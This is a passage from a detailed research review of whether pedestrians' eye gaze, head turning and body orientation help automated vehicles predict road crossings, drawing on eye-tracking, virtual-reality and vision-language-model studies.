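| 90° | 21.30 cm | 20.79 cm | 20.72 cm |
| 135° | 23.89 cm | 23.08 cm | 22.98 cm |

At 45 degrees, eye direction cut the error by 5.4% and head direction by 3.1%. At the other two angles, eye direction cut it by at most a millimetre more than head direction did. An ordinary road crossing resembles the 90-degree case, where head direction was almost as useful as eye direction. The 45-degree case is more like a car turning at an intersection and approaching a pedestrian from behind. The significance tests cover only the three angles together, so the advantage of eye direction at 45 degrees is plausible but less certain than it appears in the table.

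Li and colleagues also replaced the eye angle with a yes-or-no label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle. The error rose to 24.12 cm, slightly above the baseline. The label discards the size and timing of a turn, which seem to have been the useful information here.

The largest improvement came from combining gaze with context, which consisted of the approach angle, the shuttle's yielding, the symbol, and the number and spacing of shuttles. Context alone lowered the error by 5.17%, and adding eye direction brought the reduction to 8.47%, for an error of 21.88 cm. The combined reduction is nearly the sum of the separate reductions from context and eye direction, which suggests that gaze and context carry mostly different information.

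The researchers never combined context with head direction, so the 8.47% improvement doesn't show that a car needs to see the eyes. Their best combined model used the eye angle relative to the walking direction, and when measured that way, head direction alone had predicted slightly better than eye gaze. A model with head direction and context might therefore achieve most of the same improvement. The improvement is also small, at 2 cm, of which adding eye gaze to context contributed 0.8 cm. This is an average, so the improvement could be larger in a few cases where gaze revealed a hesitation early. Li and colleagues show some of these cases, along with others in which gaze and context made the prediction worse.

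Head direction would probably be a poorer substitute for eye gaze on a real street than in this experiment. A headset narrows the wearer's view, which encourages larger head turns and probably keeps the eyes more in line with the head. In *Reduced field of view alters scanning behaviour*, Postuma, Cornelissen and colleagues (2025) had 16 students cross a real street in Groningen with and without a cardboard frame that limited their view to 90 degrees. With the frame, the students made larger head turns and kept their eyes closer to the centre. A car would also have to estimate head direction from a few pixels, whereas the headset measured it directly.

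### What vision-language models use

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so a car could in principle use one to judge whether a pedestrian is looking at the car. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 1,360 photographs of a man at a table with two to four objects. The models had to name the object he was looking at. In some photographs he turned his head freely. In others he pointed it at a chosen object while looking at either that object or another.

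When the man moved his head naturally and there were four objects, GPT-5.2 was right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People scored 76% on a similar earlier set. When his head and eyes disagreed and there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at. Their answers hardly changed when only his eyes moved.

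Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the human participants had seen pictures of the same size, and larger versions didn't help GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few pictures in which the head and eyes point in different directions. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE, a specialised gaze model with the same bias, on part of their photographs. Its accuracy on pictures where the two directions differed rose from 16% to 34%. That supports their explanation, although the training and test pictures showed the same few people and objects.

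At the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, compared newer models on a benchmark called EyeVLM, which uses everyday pictures and video. One task was to mark the point someone is looking at, and another was to say whether one person is looking at another's face:

| Model | Error in gaze direction | F1 for "looking at a person" |
|---|---|---|
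| MTGS, a specialised gaze model | 11.0° | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4° | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 22.4° | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.9° | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on gaze | 14.2° | 0.84 |

Half of the pairs in the second task were positive, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67. The Qwen model scored barely higher before it was trained on the task, and came close to the specialised model afterwards. A general model therefore needs examples of the task before a car could use it in this way.

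The angular errors don't carry over to a car's camera. EyeVLM measures direction across the picture, towards a target that is usually visible in it, whereas a pedestrian who looks at the car is looking out of the picture, towards the lens. The "looking at a person" task is closer to judging whether a pedestrian is looking at the car, but in that task both people are in the picture.

Zhang and colleagues' accuracy results don't apply to pedestrians who appear small in the image either, because their test depends on visible eyes. At 20 m the eyes are too small to read, so a model loses nothing by ignoring them, and people would have to rely on the head too. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an eye opening spans at least 10 pixels only within about 3 m, so the bias would matter mainly at such short distances. Newer models may use the eyes better, but they can't recover detail missing from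 the image.

Such models also rely on head direction, so when one describes a distant pedestrian as "looking at the car", the answer is based on where her head is pointing. If researchers used these answers as looking labels, they would be training their detectors on head direction too, and a high score against those labels would not show whether the detectors can identify where a pedestrian's eyes are directed.

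## Whether a pedestrian who looks at the vehicle has noticed it

Even if a car could measure exactly where a pedestrian's eyes point, treating her as having seen it would still depend on premise 4, that a person who looks at the vehicle is aware of it. Some systems also rely on the converse, that a person who isn't looking is unaware. Both assumptions can be wrong, and video can't confirm either one because awareness isn't visible.

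Researchers can ask people to report when they notice something. *Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) cites a crosswalk study by Hamaoka and colleagues in which pedestrians wore sensors that recorded head turns and pressed a button when they recognised an approaching vehicle. But the study's only result on head movement was how often people turned, so it doesn't show how directly someone must face a car to notice it.

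### Looking without noticing, or noticing and misjudging

A pedestrian can look at a car without noticing it, and to a camera this looks the same as a successful check for traffic. For example, a man at the kerb who is searching for a friend in a red coat might turn his head to the left, pass his eyes over an approaching car, and step out in front of it because he was only looking for the coat. Crash researchers call this a *look-but-fail-to-see* error, though they use the term mostly for drivers, such as one who looks along a road, fails to register a motorcycle and pulls out in front of it.

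People can also notice a car and misjudge its approach. Sudkamp, Bocian and Souto (2021), in *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival*, showed 15 people pairs of videos of a car approaching on an empty road. The car vanished after three seconds, and the viewers judged either which car was faster or which would have arrived sooner. An eye tracker confirmed that they kept looking near the centre of the car's front. Even so, the cars had to differ by about 18 km/h in speed or 0.72 seconds in arrival time before viewers could reliably tell them apart.

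A difference of 0.72 seconds can determine whether a pedestrian crosses before a car arrives. At 1.4 m/s, crossing the simulated 3.36 m lane takes 2.4 seconds. A pedestrian would finish 0.6 seconds before a car that was 3.0 seconds away arrived, but would still be in the lane when a car 2.3 seconds away did. The average viewer could only just distinguish these two arrival times. Sudkamp and colleagues expect people to do better on a real street, where the car would appear about twice as large as on their monitor and there would be more depth cues. But the viewers also had no other traffic or phone call to distract them.

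*Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians* (Zito, Cazzoli and colleagues, 2015) compared 18 people in their twenties with 18 people aged 65 or over. Participants stood in front of three large screens showing a crosswalk. Cars came from the left at 30 or 50 km/h, with one gap of 1 to 7 seconds, and participants stepped forward if they would cross in that gap. Both groups looked mostly to the left, especially where the cars appeared. Yet at both speeds, the older group more often chose to cross when a car would have hit them.

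Both groups seemed to judge by distance more than by speed. A 4-second gap is 33 m at 30 km/h and 56 m at 50 km/h, and people crossed more readily in front of the faster cars although they had no more time. The older group also overestimated their own walking speed, putting it at 1.54 m/s when it was measured at 1.34 m/s. They looked at the ground more often than the younger group, so some of their errors may be due to paying less attention to the traffic. Even a correct inference that a pedestrian has noticed the car does not establish that she has judged the gap correctly.

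### Aware without looking

A woman at the kerb might see a car 40 m away, then turn to watch the pedestrian light. At 36 km/h, the car takes 4 seconds to reach her. If she doesn't look again, a detector that classifies each frame separately labels her "not looking" for nearly all of that time, although she knows the car is coming.

She might also notice the car without turning her head. People can see roughly 90 degrees or slightly more to each side, and a car 30 m away is 84 degrees from straight ahead if she faces directly across the road. She could detect its movement at the edge of her vision but would probably judge its speed poorly. Zito and colleagues suggest that older pedestrians have particular difficulty analysing the movement of a distant car in their peripheral vision.

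Pedestrians can also hear a vehicle they aren't facing. A man reading his phone might hear a delivery van behind him and stop at the kerb without looking up. A slow electric car might be too quiet for him to notice.

### Kooij and colleagues' model of awareness

Kooij and colleagues designed a model that takes earlier looks into account. They argue that whether a pedestrian stops before crossing depends largely on whether a car is on a collision course, whether he is aware of it, and where he is in relation to the kerb. The model is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which updates the probabilities of hidden variables from new observations in every frame. It has four hidden yes-or-no variables:

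- *Sees vehicle* depends on its value in the previous frame. Eight detectors, each trained on one head direction, provide the evidence.
- *Has seen vehicle* is true if it was true in the previous frame or if *sees vehicle* is true now.
- *Situation critical* depends on how close the car and the pedestrian would come if both kept their current speed and direction.
- *At kerb* depends on the pedestrian's distance from the kerb.

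*Has seen vehicle*, *situation critical* and *at kerb* together determine the probability that the pedestrian switches between walking and standing, which in turn determines his predicted position. *Sees vehicle* affects the prediction only through *has seen vehicle*, so a pedestrian who has seen the vehicle and then looks away still counts as aware.

For training, Kooij and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian saw the car whenever the pedestrian's head pointed within 45 degrees of the camera. The rule relies on head direction showing gaze and gaze showing awareness. It would count the woman whose head stops 25 degrees short of the car as having seen it, but also a man walking towards the traffic who is looking at someone on the pavement.

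This example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. A man walks towards the kerb, and there is a 90% chance that he and the car are on a collision course.

| Time before reaching the kerb | Head direction | Sees vehicle | Has seen vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Across the road | 10% | 10% |
| 1.0 s | Towards the car | 60% | 64% |
| 0.5 s | Across the road | 5% | 66% |

The 64% is the chance that he saw the car at least once, calculated as 1 − 0.90 × 0.40 if the two estimates are independent. If he stops at the kerb whenever he has seen a car on a collision course, and otherwise walks on, the chance that he stops is 0.66 × 0.90, or 59%. If he had kept facing across the road, with *sees vehicle* at 5% in the last two rows, the chance that he stops would be 17%.

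The model also uses the pedestrian's movement to update the probability that he has seen the car. If the man is almost at the kerb and still walking at full speed, that probability falls from 66% to about 35%, because that speed so close to the kerb is five times less likely if he is about to stop than if he is not. This can correct errors by the head detectors, as Kooij and colleagues saw in their recordings. But if the man saw the car and decided to cross anyway, the model would wrongly classify him as probably unaware of it.

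*Has seen vehicle* also never expires. A look from ten seconds ago counts as much as a look from half a second ago, although the pedestrian may have lost track of the car since then. False detections can also accumulate. If each frame wrongly added an independent 1% chance of a look, the estimated probability that a man had seen the vehicle would reach 55% after five seconds at 16 frames per second, even if he never turned his head. The real model links successive frames, which should slow this build-up.

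### What awareness added to the predictions

Kooij and colleagues tested the model on 58 sequences of four men at eight locations, filmed with a stereo camera in a vehicle. They compared it with a simpler model that also switches between walking and standing but uses only the man's movement. The table shows how well each version predicted the man's position about one second ahead in critical situations, where a collision would follow unless he or the car stopped. The scores are average log-likelihoods, so higher is better, and an increase of 0.7 means about twice the probability density at the man's true position.

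| What the man did | Movement only | Plus danger | Plus danger and awareness | Plus danger, awareness and kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the car, crossed | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| Saw the car, stopped | −1.26 | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.33 |
| Saw the car, crossed | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.90 |

The full model was much better than the movement-only model at predicting that a man would stop. It reduced the position error by up to 0.39 m around the moment he reached the kerb. This is useful because a difference of 30 cm can determine whether a pedestrian is in the car's path.

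Most of this gain came from danger and the kerb. For men who stopped, danger raised the score by 0.46, awareness by another 0.10 and the kerb by 0.37. Awareness helped more with men who crossed without seeing the car. Adding danger alone had made those predictions worse, because the model predicted that some of the men would stop. Adding awareness reversed almost all of that loss. Kooij and colleagues didn't test danger and the kerb without awareness, so we can't tell how much awareness contributes to the full model.

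The full model did worst with men who saw the car and crossed anyway. Kooij and colleagues suggest that a system could use the low score to detect unusual behaviour and then fall back on a simpler model. When they replaced the head detectors' output with more accurate, hand-labelled head directions, the scores improved to −0.32 for men who crossed without seeing the car and −0.12 for men who stopped, but fell to −3.67 for men who saw the car and crossed.

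Kooij and colleagues left the men who saw the car and crossed anyway out of the training data, which is partly why the model learned that seeing a car on a collision course leads to stopping. The scenes were also staged, with both the driver and the pedestrian following instructions, so the men presumably knew about the car even in the sequences labelled "vehicle not seen". The model therefore learned how people behave when asked to act as if they were unaware. Each test left out only one sequence, so the training data could still include other sequences of the same man. The results show that the method can use awareness, but they can't show how often real pedestrians stop after looking.

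Later work extended the approach. The journal version, *Context-based path prediction for targets with switching dynamics* (Kooij, Flohr and colleagues, 2019), presents it for moving targets in general. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) describes a model by Blaiotta that combines a yes-or-no awareness variable with forces representing how pedestrians react to their surroundings. *Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* adds the driver's awareness of the pedestrian, since a driver who has seen the pedestrian may brake.

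### Whether pedestrians can see the driver's eyes

Eye contact requires the pedestrian to notice the car and also to see that the driver has noticed her. Official advice often assumes this is possible. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, quote guidance from California, Arizona and Alberta that tells pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers.

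AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, argue that pedestrians usually can't see a driver's eyes in time. They showed 180 online participants photographs of a car at distances of 5 to 30 m, in nine lighting conditions, and asked whether they could see where the driver was looking. At 15 m, 91% of the answers were "I can't see", as were about 60% at 5 m. When participants did choose between "forward" and "to the camera", they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

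People seem to overestimate what they can see through a windscreen. Before this test and a similar one about whether a driver was present, 66% of participants said they try to make eye contact when crossing. The share who believed pedestrians can make eye contact through a windscreen fell from 79% before the tests to 53% afterwards.

AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians mostly decide whether to cross based on the car's movement. At 20 mph, a car 30 m away arrives in 3.3 seconds, a gap they consider too short for pedestrians to accept. Anyone who crosses in front of it must therefore have decided earlier, when the driver was even harder to see.

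This argument works for a car that keeps its speed, but less well for one that slows down. Schwartz and Gronier (2025), in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, cite a study of zebra crossings without traffic lights in which 46% of pedestrians waited for vehicles to stop before crossing. By then, the car may be close enough for some of them to see the driver. Photographs also leave out movement, such as the driver nodding or turning their head, which may be easier to see than the eyes.

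Lee and colleagues also found that pedestrians rely mainly on how vehicles move. They observed 701 interactions between pedestrians and vehicles at six locations in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers rarely honked or flashed their headlights, and drivers and pedestrians rarely used hand gestures. In a questionnaire after crossing, pedestrians were more likely to say they had used the vehicle's behaviour than signals from the driver. But the study concentrated on cues that observers could easily identify, which mutual gaze through a windscreen is not, so the rarity of gestures doesn't show that eye contact is rare.

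Other studies suggest that a pedestrian's gaze affects the driver. In a field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues (2015), which AlAdawy and colleagues describe, more drivers stopped at a crosswalk when a pedestrian looked them in the eyes than when the pedestrian looked above their heads. Schwartz and Gronier cite a study in which drivers approached faster and slowed more abruptly without eye contact. Dey and Terken (2017), also cited by AlAdawy and colleagues, suggest that pedestrians seek eye contact only when a car behaves unexpectedly.

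These findings are compatible with the photograph test. AlAdawy and colleagues distinguish between looking to see and looking to communicate. In daylight, a driver can often see a pedestrian's face while reflections on the windscreen hide the driver from the pedestrian. The pedestrian's look can then make the driver more likely to yield, even without eye contact. When the car slows, the pedestrian may believe she made eye contact.

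### When no one is driving

A pedestrian who looks at a driverless car can still see how it moves, but there is no driver to confirm having seen her. Her look affects the car only if its designers have programmed it to respond. The car's software records whether its sensors have detected her, but she can't see that record.

Experiments with hidden drivers give mixed evidence on how much this matters. AlAdawy and colleagues describe a study by Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) in which most pedestrians managed to cross in front of a seemingly driverless car by relying on its movement. Of those interviewed afterwards, 80% had noticed the missing driver, though it is unclear whether they noticed before deciding to cross. In another study by Lundgren and colleagues (2017), many participants said they wouldn't cross in front of a driverless vehicle because nobody could confirm having seen them.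 What people say about eye contact may not match what they do, as the photograph test also suggests.

Schwartz and Gronier cite evidence that pedestrians tend to stop relying on eye contact when the occupant of an automated car is passive, but the 14 people in their focus groups still considered cues from drivers important. To replace those cues, they preferred a green pedestrian crossing projected onto the road to show that the car would wait.

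Pedestrians may also look at a driverless car for different reasons. The cars in the JAAD and PIE datasets had human drivers, so some of the recorded looks may have been attempts to get a driver's attention. A pedestrian facing an empty driver's seat might look for longer because she can't tell whether the car has detected her. A detector would correctly mark her as looking, and she would be aware of the car, but she might not know whether it would stop.

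## Whether looking and head turning predict crossing

A pedestrian who has noticed an approaching car will probably look at it whether she crosses in front of it or lets it pass. Premise 5 is that orientation and looking provide information about crossing that movement and position do not. To test it, researchers have to compare people who crossed with people who waited. Several studies of head movement recorded only people who crossed, so they show how people look around before crossing but not whether looking predicts crossing.

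### People look before crossing and before waiting

In the JAAD count from *Agreeing To Cross*, 86% of the people who crossed had looked at the traffic first, but so had 62% of those who did not cross on camera. A look was only 1.4 times as common among people who crossed. If a car started with a 50% estimate that someone would cross, a look would raise it to 58%. Not looking would lower it to 27%, though that figure depends heavily on the count's 56 ambiguous cases.

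Testing whether looking predicts crossing requires comparing how often people look when they cross and when they wait, but researchers sometimes quote only the share of crossers who looked. In *A distributed simulation study to investigate pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions and head movements*, Lyu, Lee and colleagues (2024) call head movements a strong indicator of crossing, citing two observation studies in which people faced the approaching cars in about 90% of crossings at places without traffic lights. If 90% of the people who wait also face the cars, looking doesn't help to tell the two groups apart.

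In *A low complexity contextual stacked ensemble-learning approach for pedestrian intent prediction*, Chiang, Fathy and colleagues (2024) compared JAAD's behaviour labels for pedestrians who crossed and those who did not, using the period before any crossing. Pedestrians labelled as looking were almost equally likely to cross or not. In the part of JAAD with behaviour labels, 56% of their training examples and 40% of their test examples were crossings, so an almost even split is about what one would expect if looking did not help predict crossing. They suggest that people who look may be standing by.

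In the earlier count, 71% of those who looked went on to cross. Part of the difference may arise because Rasouli and colleagues counted each person once, whereas Chiang and colleagues used labels that can change from frame to frame. With those labels, a long look may count for more than a short one. Suppose 70 people who cross each look for 1 second, and 30 people who wait each look for 2.3 seconds. Then 70% of the people who look go on to cross, but only about half of the "looking" frames show someone who will. The second percentage applies to a car that judges single frames.

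### Head turning compared with walking speed

In *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*, Theisen, Bergen and colleagues (2025) measured how the head moves over several seconds. At the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig, 36 people wore a virtual-reality headset on an omnidirectional treadmill, which lets a person walk in any direction while motorised rollers carry them back to the middle. Participants walked up to the kerb and decided on the way whether to cross, as people often do on real streets, whereas most earlier laboratory studies had people start from a standstill at the kerb.

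Each person walked down a virtual alley and crossed 40 two-lane roads. On 36 of them, a single driverless car approached at a constant 30, 40 or 50 km/h, equally often from the left and the right. The car came into view as the pedestrian left the alley, 5.5 m from the kerb, and was then 11 to 18 seconds away. Theisen and colleagues excluded three people who had always crossed first or always waited, and one whose speed data were faulty, leaving 32 people and 1,152 trials.

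The head measure was the turning rate in degrees per second, regardless of direction. Someone who turns 60 degrees to the left and back within a second scores 120. The table shows how well this rate and the walking speed separated crossing from waiting:

| Time after the car could first be seen | AUROC, head-turning rate | AUROC, walking speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1 to 2 s | 0.67 | 0.60 |
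| 0 to 3 s, taken together | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 5 to 6 s | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Walking speed became a better predictor than head cues after three to four seconds, about 2 m from the kerb, when people who meant to wait were slowing down. People who crossed reached the kerb after about 5.5 seconds. The 0.99 in the last row therefore comes mostly from distinguishing people who are stepping onto the road from people who have almost stopped, which is too late to count as a forecast.

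Early in a trial, head turning predicts crossing modestly better than walking speed does. If each measure's values in crossing and waiting trials follow bell curves of equal width, and half the trials are crossings, the best threshold would classify about 65% of trials correctly using the first three seconds of head turning, compared with about 60% using walking speed.

A car would probably do worse than the average AUROC of 0.71 that Theisen and colleagues found. They calculated the AUROC separately for each person, comparing that person's crossings with the same person's waits, and then averaged the results. A car typically meets a pedestrian only once, so it has to apply one threshold both to people who turn their heads constantly and to people who hardly turn them at all.

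### Checking the other side

The timing of the head turns suggests why they are informative. In the alley, people faced straight ahead. Roughly two seconds before reaching the end, they began to turn their heads by about 60 degrees, usually to the left, because cars in the nearer lane come from that side in Germany.

If the car was on that side, pedestrians who would cross soon turned to check the other direction, at a peak rate of 80 to 100 degrees per second, and then looked back at the car before stepping off the kerb. Those who would wait mostly kept watching the car. Their turning rate peaked at about half that level and began to rise half a second to a second later. Theisen and colleagues infer that the people who checked the other side had already decided to cross.

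They also describe a similar result from an earlier study by Kloeden and colleagues (2014). Among people who walked straight towards a road, those who were going to stop no longer looked both ways and looked only at the approaching vehicle.

This changes how a car should interpret a pedestrian who turns her head away. A detector that classifies each frame separately would mark her as "not looking" just when a crossing had become more likely. Kooij and colleagues' model, which treats any earlier look as lasting awareness, would give her the same "has seen vehicle" value as someone who kept watching the car. Neither method uses the order of the looks, which distinguished the two groups in Braunschweig.

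The turning rate doesn't capture that order well either. People who first looked to the wrong side then turned their heads about 120 degrees to find the car, at more than 120 degrees per second, whether or not they went on to cross. Their turning rates differed only afterwards, at about 40 degrees per second for those who crossed and 20 for those who waited. Measuring whether a pedestrian looks at the car and then away from it might therefore predict crossing better than the turning rate, which ignores direction. Theisen and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles use such a sequence, but their AUROC figures are for the turning rate alone.

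### Whether a car could see it

The headset measured head direction 50 times a second and almost without error. A car has to estimate it from an image, and in this experiment the car was far away during the seconds when head direction had its advantage. Three seconds after coming into view, the car was still at least 8 seconds from the pedestrian, which is 67 m at 30 km/h. At that distance, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a head is about 2 pixels wide. People may go through the same sequence when a car is closer, but the experiment did not include shorter gaps.

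Noise is a particular problem when measuring how fast a head turns. At 20 m, the typical error of a head angle is about 20 degrees. If a car takes two such readings half a second apart and their errors are independent, a still head will appear to turn at 45 degrees per second on average, which is about the same as the peak rate of the people who waited. The errors don't cancel out over time because the rate ignores direction, so every false turn adds to it. Smoothing the angles before calculating the rate would help, but it would also make quick glances look slower.

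The strength of smoothing affected the results even with the headset's clean data. When Theisen and colleagues varied it over a hundredfold range, the head stayed ahead of walking speed during the approach, but the difference lost statistical significance at some settings.

The virtual street also differed from a real one in ways that could shift the comparison in either direction:

- The headset's narrow view, 110 degrees, probably slowed people's head turns, so Theisen and colleagues expect that turning rates could be higher in real traffic.
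- The street had no other pedestrians or advertisements to look at. On a busy street, many head turns would have nothing to do with crossing.
- The treadmill made people take about twice as long to stop as pedestrians do in real traffic. If real pedestrians slow down more sharply, walking speed could separate the groups sooner than it did here.
- The car made no sound and never responded, so people had no reason to watch whether it would yield.

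### The Leeds experiments

Two studies at the University of Leeds also found that people turn their heads more just before they cross. In both studies, participants wore tracking glasses in a room whose walls showed a virtual street, and they started from a standstill at the kerb.

Lyu and colleagues had 25 people cross a one-way, single-lane road between two cars. A program or a second participant at a driving simulator controlled the second car, which either braked or kept its speed. The researchers analysed 461 crossings and 290 trials without a crossing. From two seconds before stepping off the kerb, people who crossed turned their heads significantly faster than people who waited. The researchers also counted larger head turns over a longer period and reported a median of 2 for crossings and 1 for waits. But they reported an average of about 0.9 for both, which can't be right for the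 crossings, since a count with a median of 2 has an average of at least 1.

The comparison between the groups has two weaknesses. About 80% of the crossings came from trials in which the car braked, whereas 98% of the waits came from trials in which it didn't, so the difference in head movement could be a response to the car's behaviour. The researchers also lined up the two groups at different moments, using the step onto the road for people who crossed and the moment the second car passed for people who waited. People have different reasons to move their heads, or keep them still, when a car is passing than when they are about to step out. Theisen and colleagues avoided this second problem by starting the clock for both groups when the car could first be seen.

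A fairer test would use only the trials in which the car kept its speed. In those trials, people crossed 93 times and waited 283 times, but Lyu and colleagues describe only the people who crossed. Most of them set off about a second after the first car had passed, and the researchers suspect that they were turning their heads to follow that car.

In *Interpreting pedestrians’ head movements when encountering automated vehicles at a virtual crossroad*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) had 38 people cross at a virtual crossroads as an automated car approached from the right. Head turning increased about one second before they set off. But the analysis covers only the 480 trials in which people crossed before the car, not the 431 in which they let it pass, so it can't show whether people turned their heads less when they waited.

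Real traffic recordings can have the same gap. For *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019), Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues searched recordings of about 200,000 miles of driving around Boston for pedestrians who crossed in front of a moving car, and noted whether each one's head pointed towards the driver, away or down. They acknowledge that the recordings include nobody who decided against crossing, so even complete head labels could not show where pedestrians look before they decide to wait.

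The Leeds results suggest that head turning reflects how unsure people are as well as whether they are about to cross. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people turned their heads least while crossing in front of the program-controlled car that braked gently. They crossed late, when it was 21 m away on average and had clearly begun to yield. With a human driver, who usually braked earlier, they set off when the car was still 41 m away and turned their heads more. A person who walks across in front of a stopped car may therefore hardly turn their head.

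Head turning can be a misleading cue at marked crossings. Half of Yang and colleagues' trials included a zebra crossing. People crossed before the car in 64% of those trials, compared with 42% of the others, yet those who crossed at the zebra turned their heads about 15% more slowly on average than those who crossed without one. At a given place, a burst of head turning may mean that someone is about to cross, but a car that used the same head-turning threshold everywhere would tend to miss people on zebra crossings, where they usually have priority.

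### What the torso adds

There is much less evidence on body orientation alone. In Braunschweig everyone walked straight towards the road, so their torsos presumably faced the same way whether they then crossed or waited. The same is true of many people at a kerb. A torso facing the road is probably better evidence that someone wants to cross than that they will cross now. It could distinguish someone at the kerb from someone looking into a shop window, but it would not identify which of the PIE pedestrians who wanted to cross did so in front of the car.

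Body direction should be more informative about people who walk along the pavement and then turn towards the road. Theisen and colleagues report that Kloeden and colleagues also studied this case, using motion sensors attached to the heads of people walking parallel to a road. The increase in head turns let them detect an upcoming crossing, on average, 3.8 seconds before the person had turned more than 20 degrees from a straight path. A car would need a change of about that size to be confident that the torso had turned, since body-angle estimates on a new street are typically off by about 15 degrees. Head turns would therefore give several seconds more warning than body direction. However, this average does not measure false alarms, and people who keep walking without crossing also look around.

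When a pedestrian starts from a standstill, the first bodily sign of crossing may be a forward lean. Theisen and colleagues cite motion-tracking work by Kalantarov and colleagues (2018) in which the head and shoulders moved forward 0.8 seconds before the foot left the ground, the hips 0.6 seconds before, and the knee 0.3 seconds before. A car at 36 km/h travels 8 m in 0.8 seconds. A pose network could in principle detect the lean without knowing which way the torso faces.

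### Hiding the head from observers

People think head movements help them predict whether a pedestrian will cross. In a study by Schmidt and colleagues (2008), which Theisen and colleagues describe, participants watched traffic videos and explained how they made this prediction. Head movements accounted for 28% of their comments, more than the way people walked (24%), the traffic (16%) or the legs and feet (10%).

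In a follow-up study, *Pedestrians at the kerb* (2009), Schmidt and Färber hid parts of the scene. According to Theisen and colleagues, observers made significantly more mistakes only when the whole body was hidden, not when just the head or just the legs were covered. The Universität der Bundeswehr München's *ADAS Behavior Prediction* page labels the whole-body condition "only position visible".

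Covering the head may have made no significant difference to accuracy because the head and the rest of the body carry much of the same information. Someone who is about to step out checks both directions, but she also shifts her weight and keeps walking, so an observer who can't see her face can use her legs. The head would then be a useful cue that other cues can replace. People may also name the head because a turn is easy to notice and describe, while they base their judgement mostly on something else. Covering the head could still have reduced accuracy slightly, since a small loss can go undetected in an experiment of this kind.

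The follow-up also suggests that observers who see only trajectories are hindered by the lack of posture cues rather than the lack of surrounding traffic. Hiding the body significantly increased observers' mistakes, but hiding the traffic did not.

### Differences between people and places

The participants in Braunschweig were 19 to 46 years old, because the treadmill carries a risk of falling. Older people may give a weaker signal. Hamaoka, Hagiwara and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on the Behavior of Pedestrians when Confirming Approach*, measured head turns on a crosswalk while cars turned across it. People turned their heads more as they neared the crosswalk and again near the point where their path met the car's. Head turns were less frequent among elderly people, at night, and when the car came from behind. A car therefore has fewer head turns to detect at night, when it also has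 a poorer view of the head.

Head turning can also change when the decision to cross doesn't. In *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians’ road crossing* (Wiczorek and Protzak, 2022), 23 people aged 65 to 83 crossed virtual streets with a walking frame. In half the trials, cuffs on their arms vibrated shortly before the kerb. Their head movement score was 7.9 with the vibration and 6.5 without it, on the same streets. The score was 8.0 when cars drove past and still 6.4 when the road was empty. Most of this head turning was a search for traffic that people would have made whether or not they found any. In a field test with 26 people, Wiczorek and Protzak also found different patterns of checking at marked and unmarked crossings.

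Pedestrians using phones may not look for traffic before crossing. *Design of a real-time computer-vision and gaze-based pedestrian warning system* (Kumaaravelu, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft, cites a video study of crosswalks in which people using phones did not look to either side before they crossed. It also cites a finding that people who text while walking are 3.9 times as likely to cross unsafely as attentive pedestrians. A predictor that relies on head turning would miss the people most likely to step out without warning.

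Country matters at least because people drive on different sides of the road. A pedestrian who looks left first is checking the nearer lane in Germany but the farther lane in Britain. Researchers filmed JAAD mainly in Kremenchuk and PIE in Toronto. Traffic keeps to the right in both cities, so a model that learned which way people turn first would have to be mirrored for London. Individual habits would still make the pattern less consistent, since some of the participants in Braunschweig always looked right first. None of the experiments compared countries directly, so it is unclear whether people in different places also differ in how often or how quickly they check.

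Head turning may also change as people get used to automated cars. Yang and colleagues found that people turned their heads slightly less often each time they met the yielding car again. They also made fewer head turns before setting off when a light band on the car showed that it was giving way, with 1.6 turns compared with 1.9 without the light.

### What each feature can predict

The evidence supports different readings for four features that a car might extract from a pedestrian's posture:

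| Feature | What it suggests | When it appears | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single look at the car | Little about crossing or waiting | Before both | Phone users may cross without one |
| A sustained look at the car | Waiting | Once the pedestrian has found the car | The car slows down |
| A look at the car, then a quick check of the other side | Crossing | From about 4 s before the kerb | A search for other traffic |
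| A torso turned towards the road | Wanting to cross | After the head, in people walking along the road | Bus passengers and others who merely face the road |

The third row has the best experimental support, but that support comes mainly from one virtual street. The fourth row is mostly inference. In all four cases, walking speed becomes the better guide in about the last 2 m before the kerb, at least for people who don't stop there first.

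The exception in the second row matters most for an automated vehicle, because the vehicle causes it. The car in Braunschweig never yielded, so people who kept watching it had to let it pass. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, people crossed in 92% of trials when the car braked and in 23% when it did not. A pedestrian who stares at an approaching car will probably wait if it keeps its speed. If it brakes, she may be waiting for it to slow down enough for her to cross.

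## How much the cues add to crossing prediction models

The experiments on head turning compared what people do before crossing with what they do before waiting. Machine-learning researchers test premise 5 differently, by training a network to predict crossings from several inputs, then removing the posture input and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Even if a cue differs between people who cross and people who wait, it may not improve the predictions of a network that already has the pedestrian's position and the car's speed.

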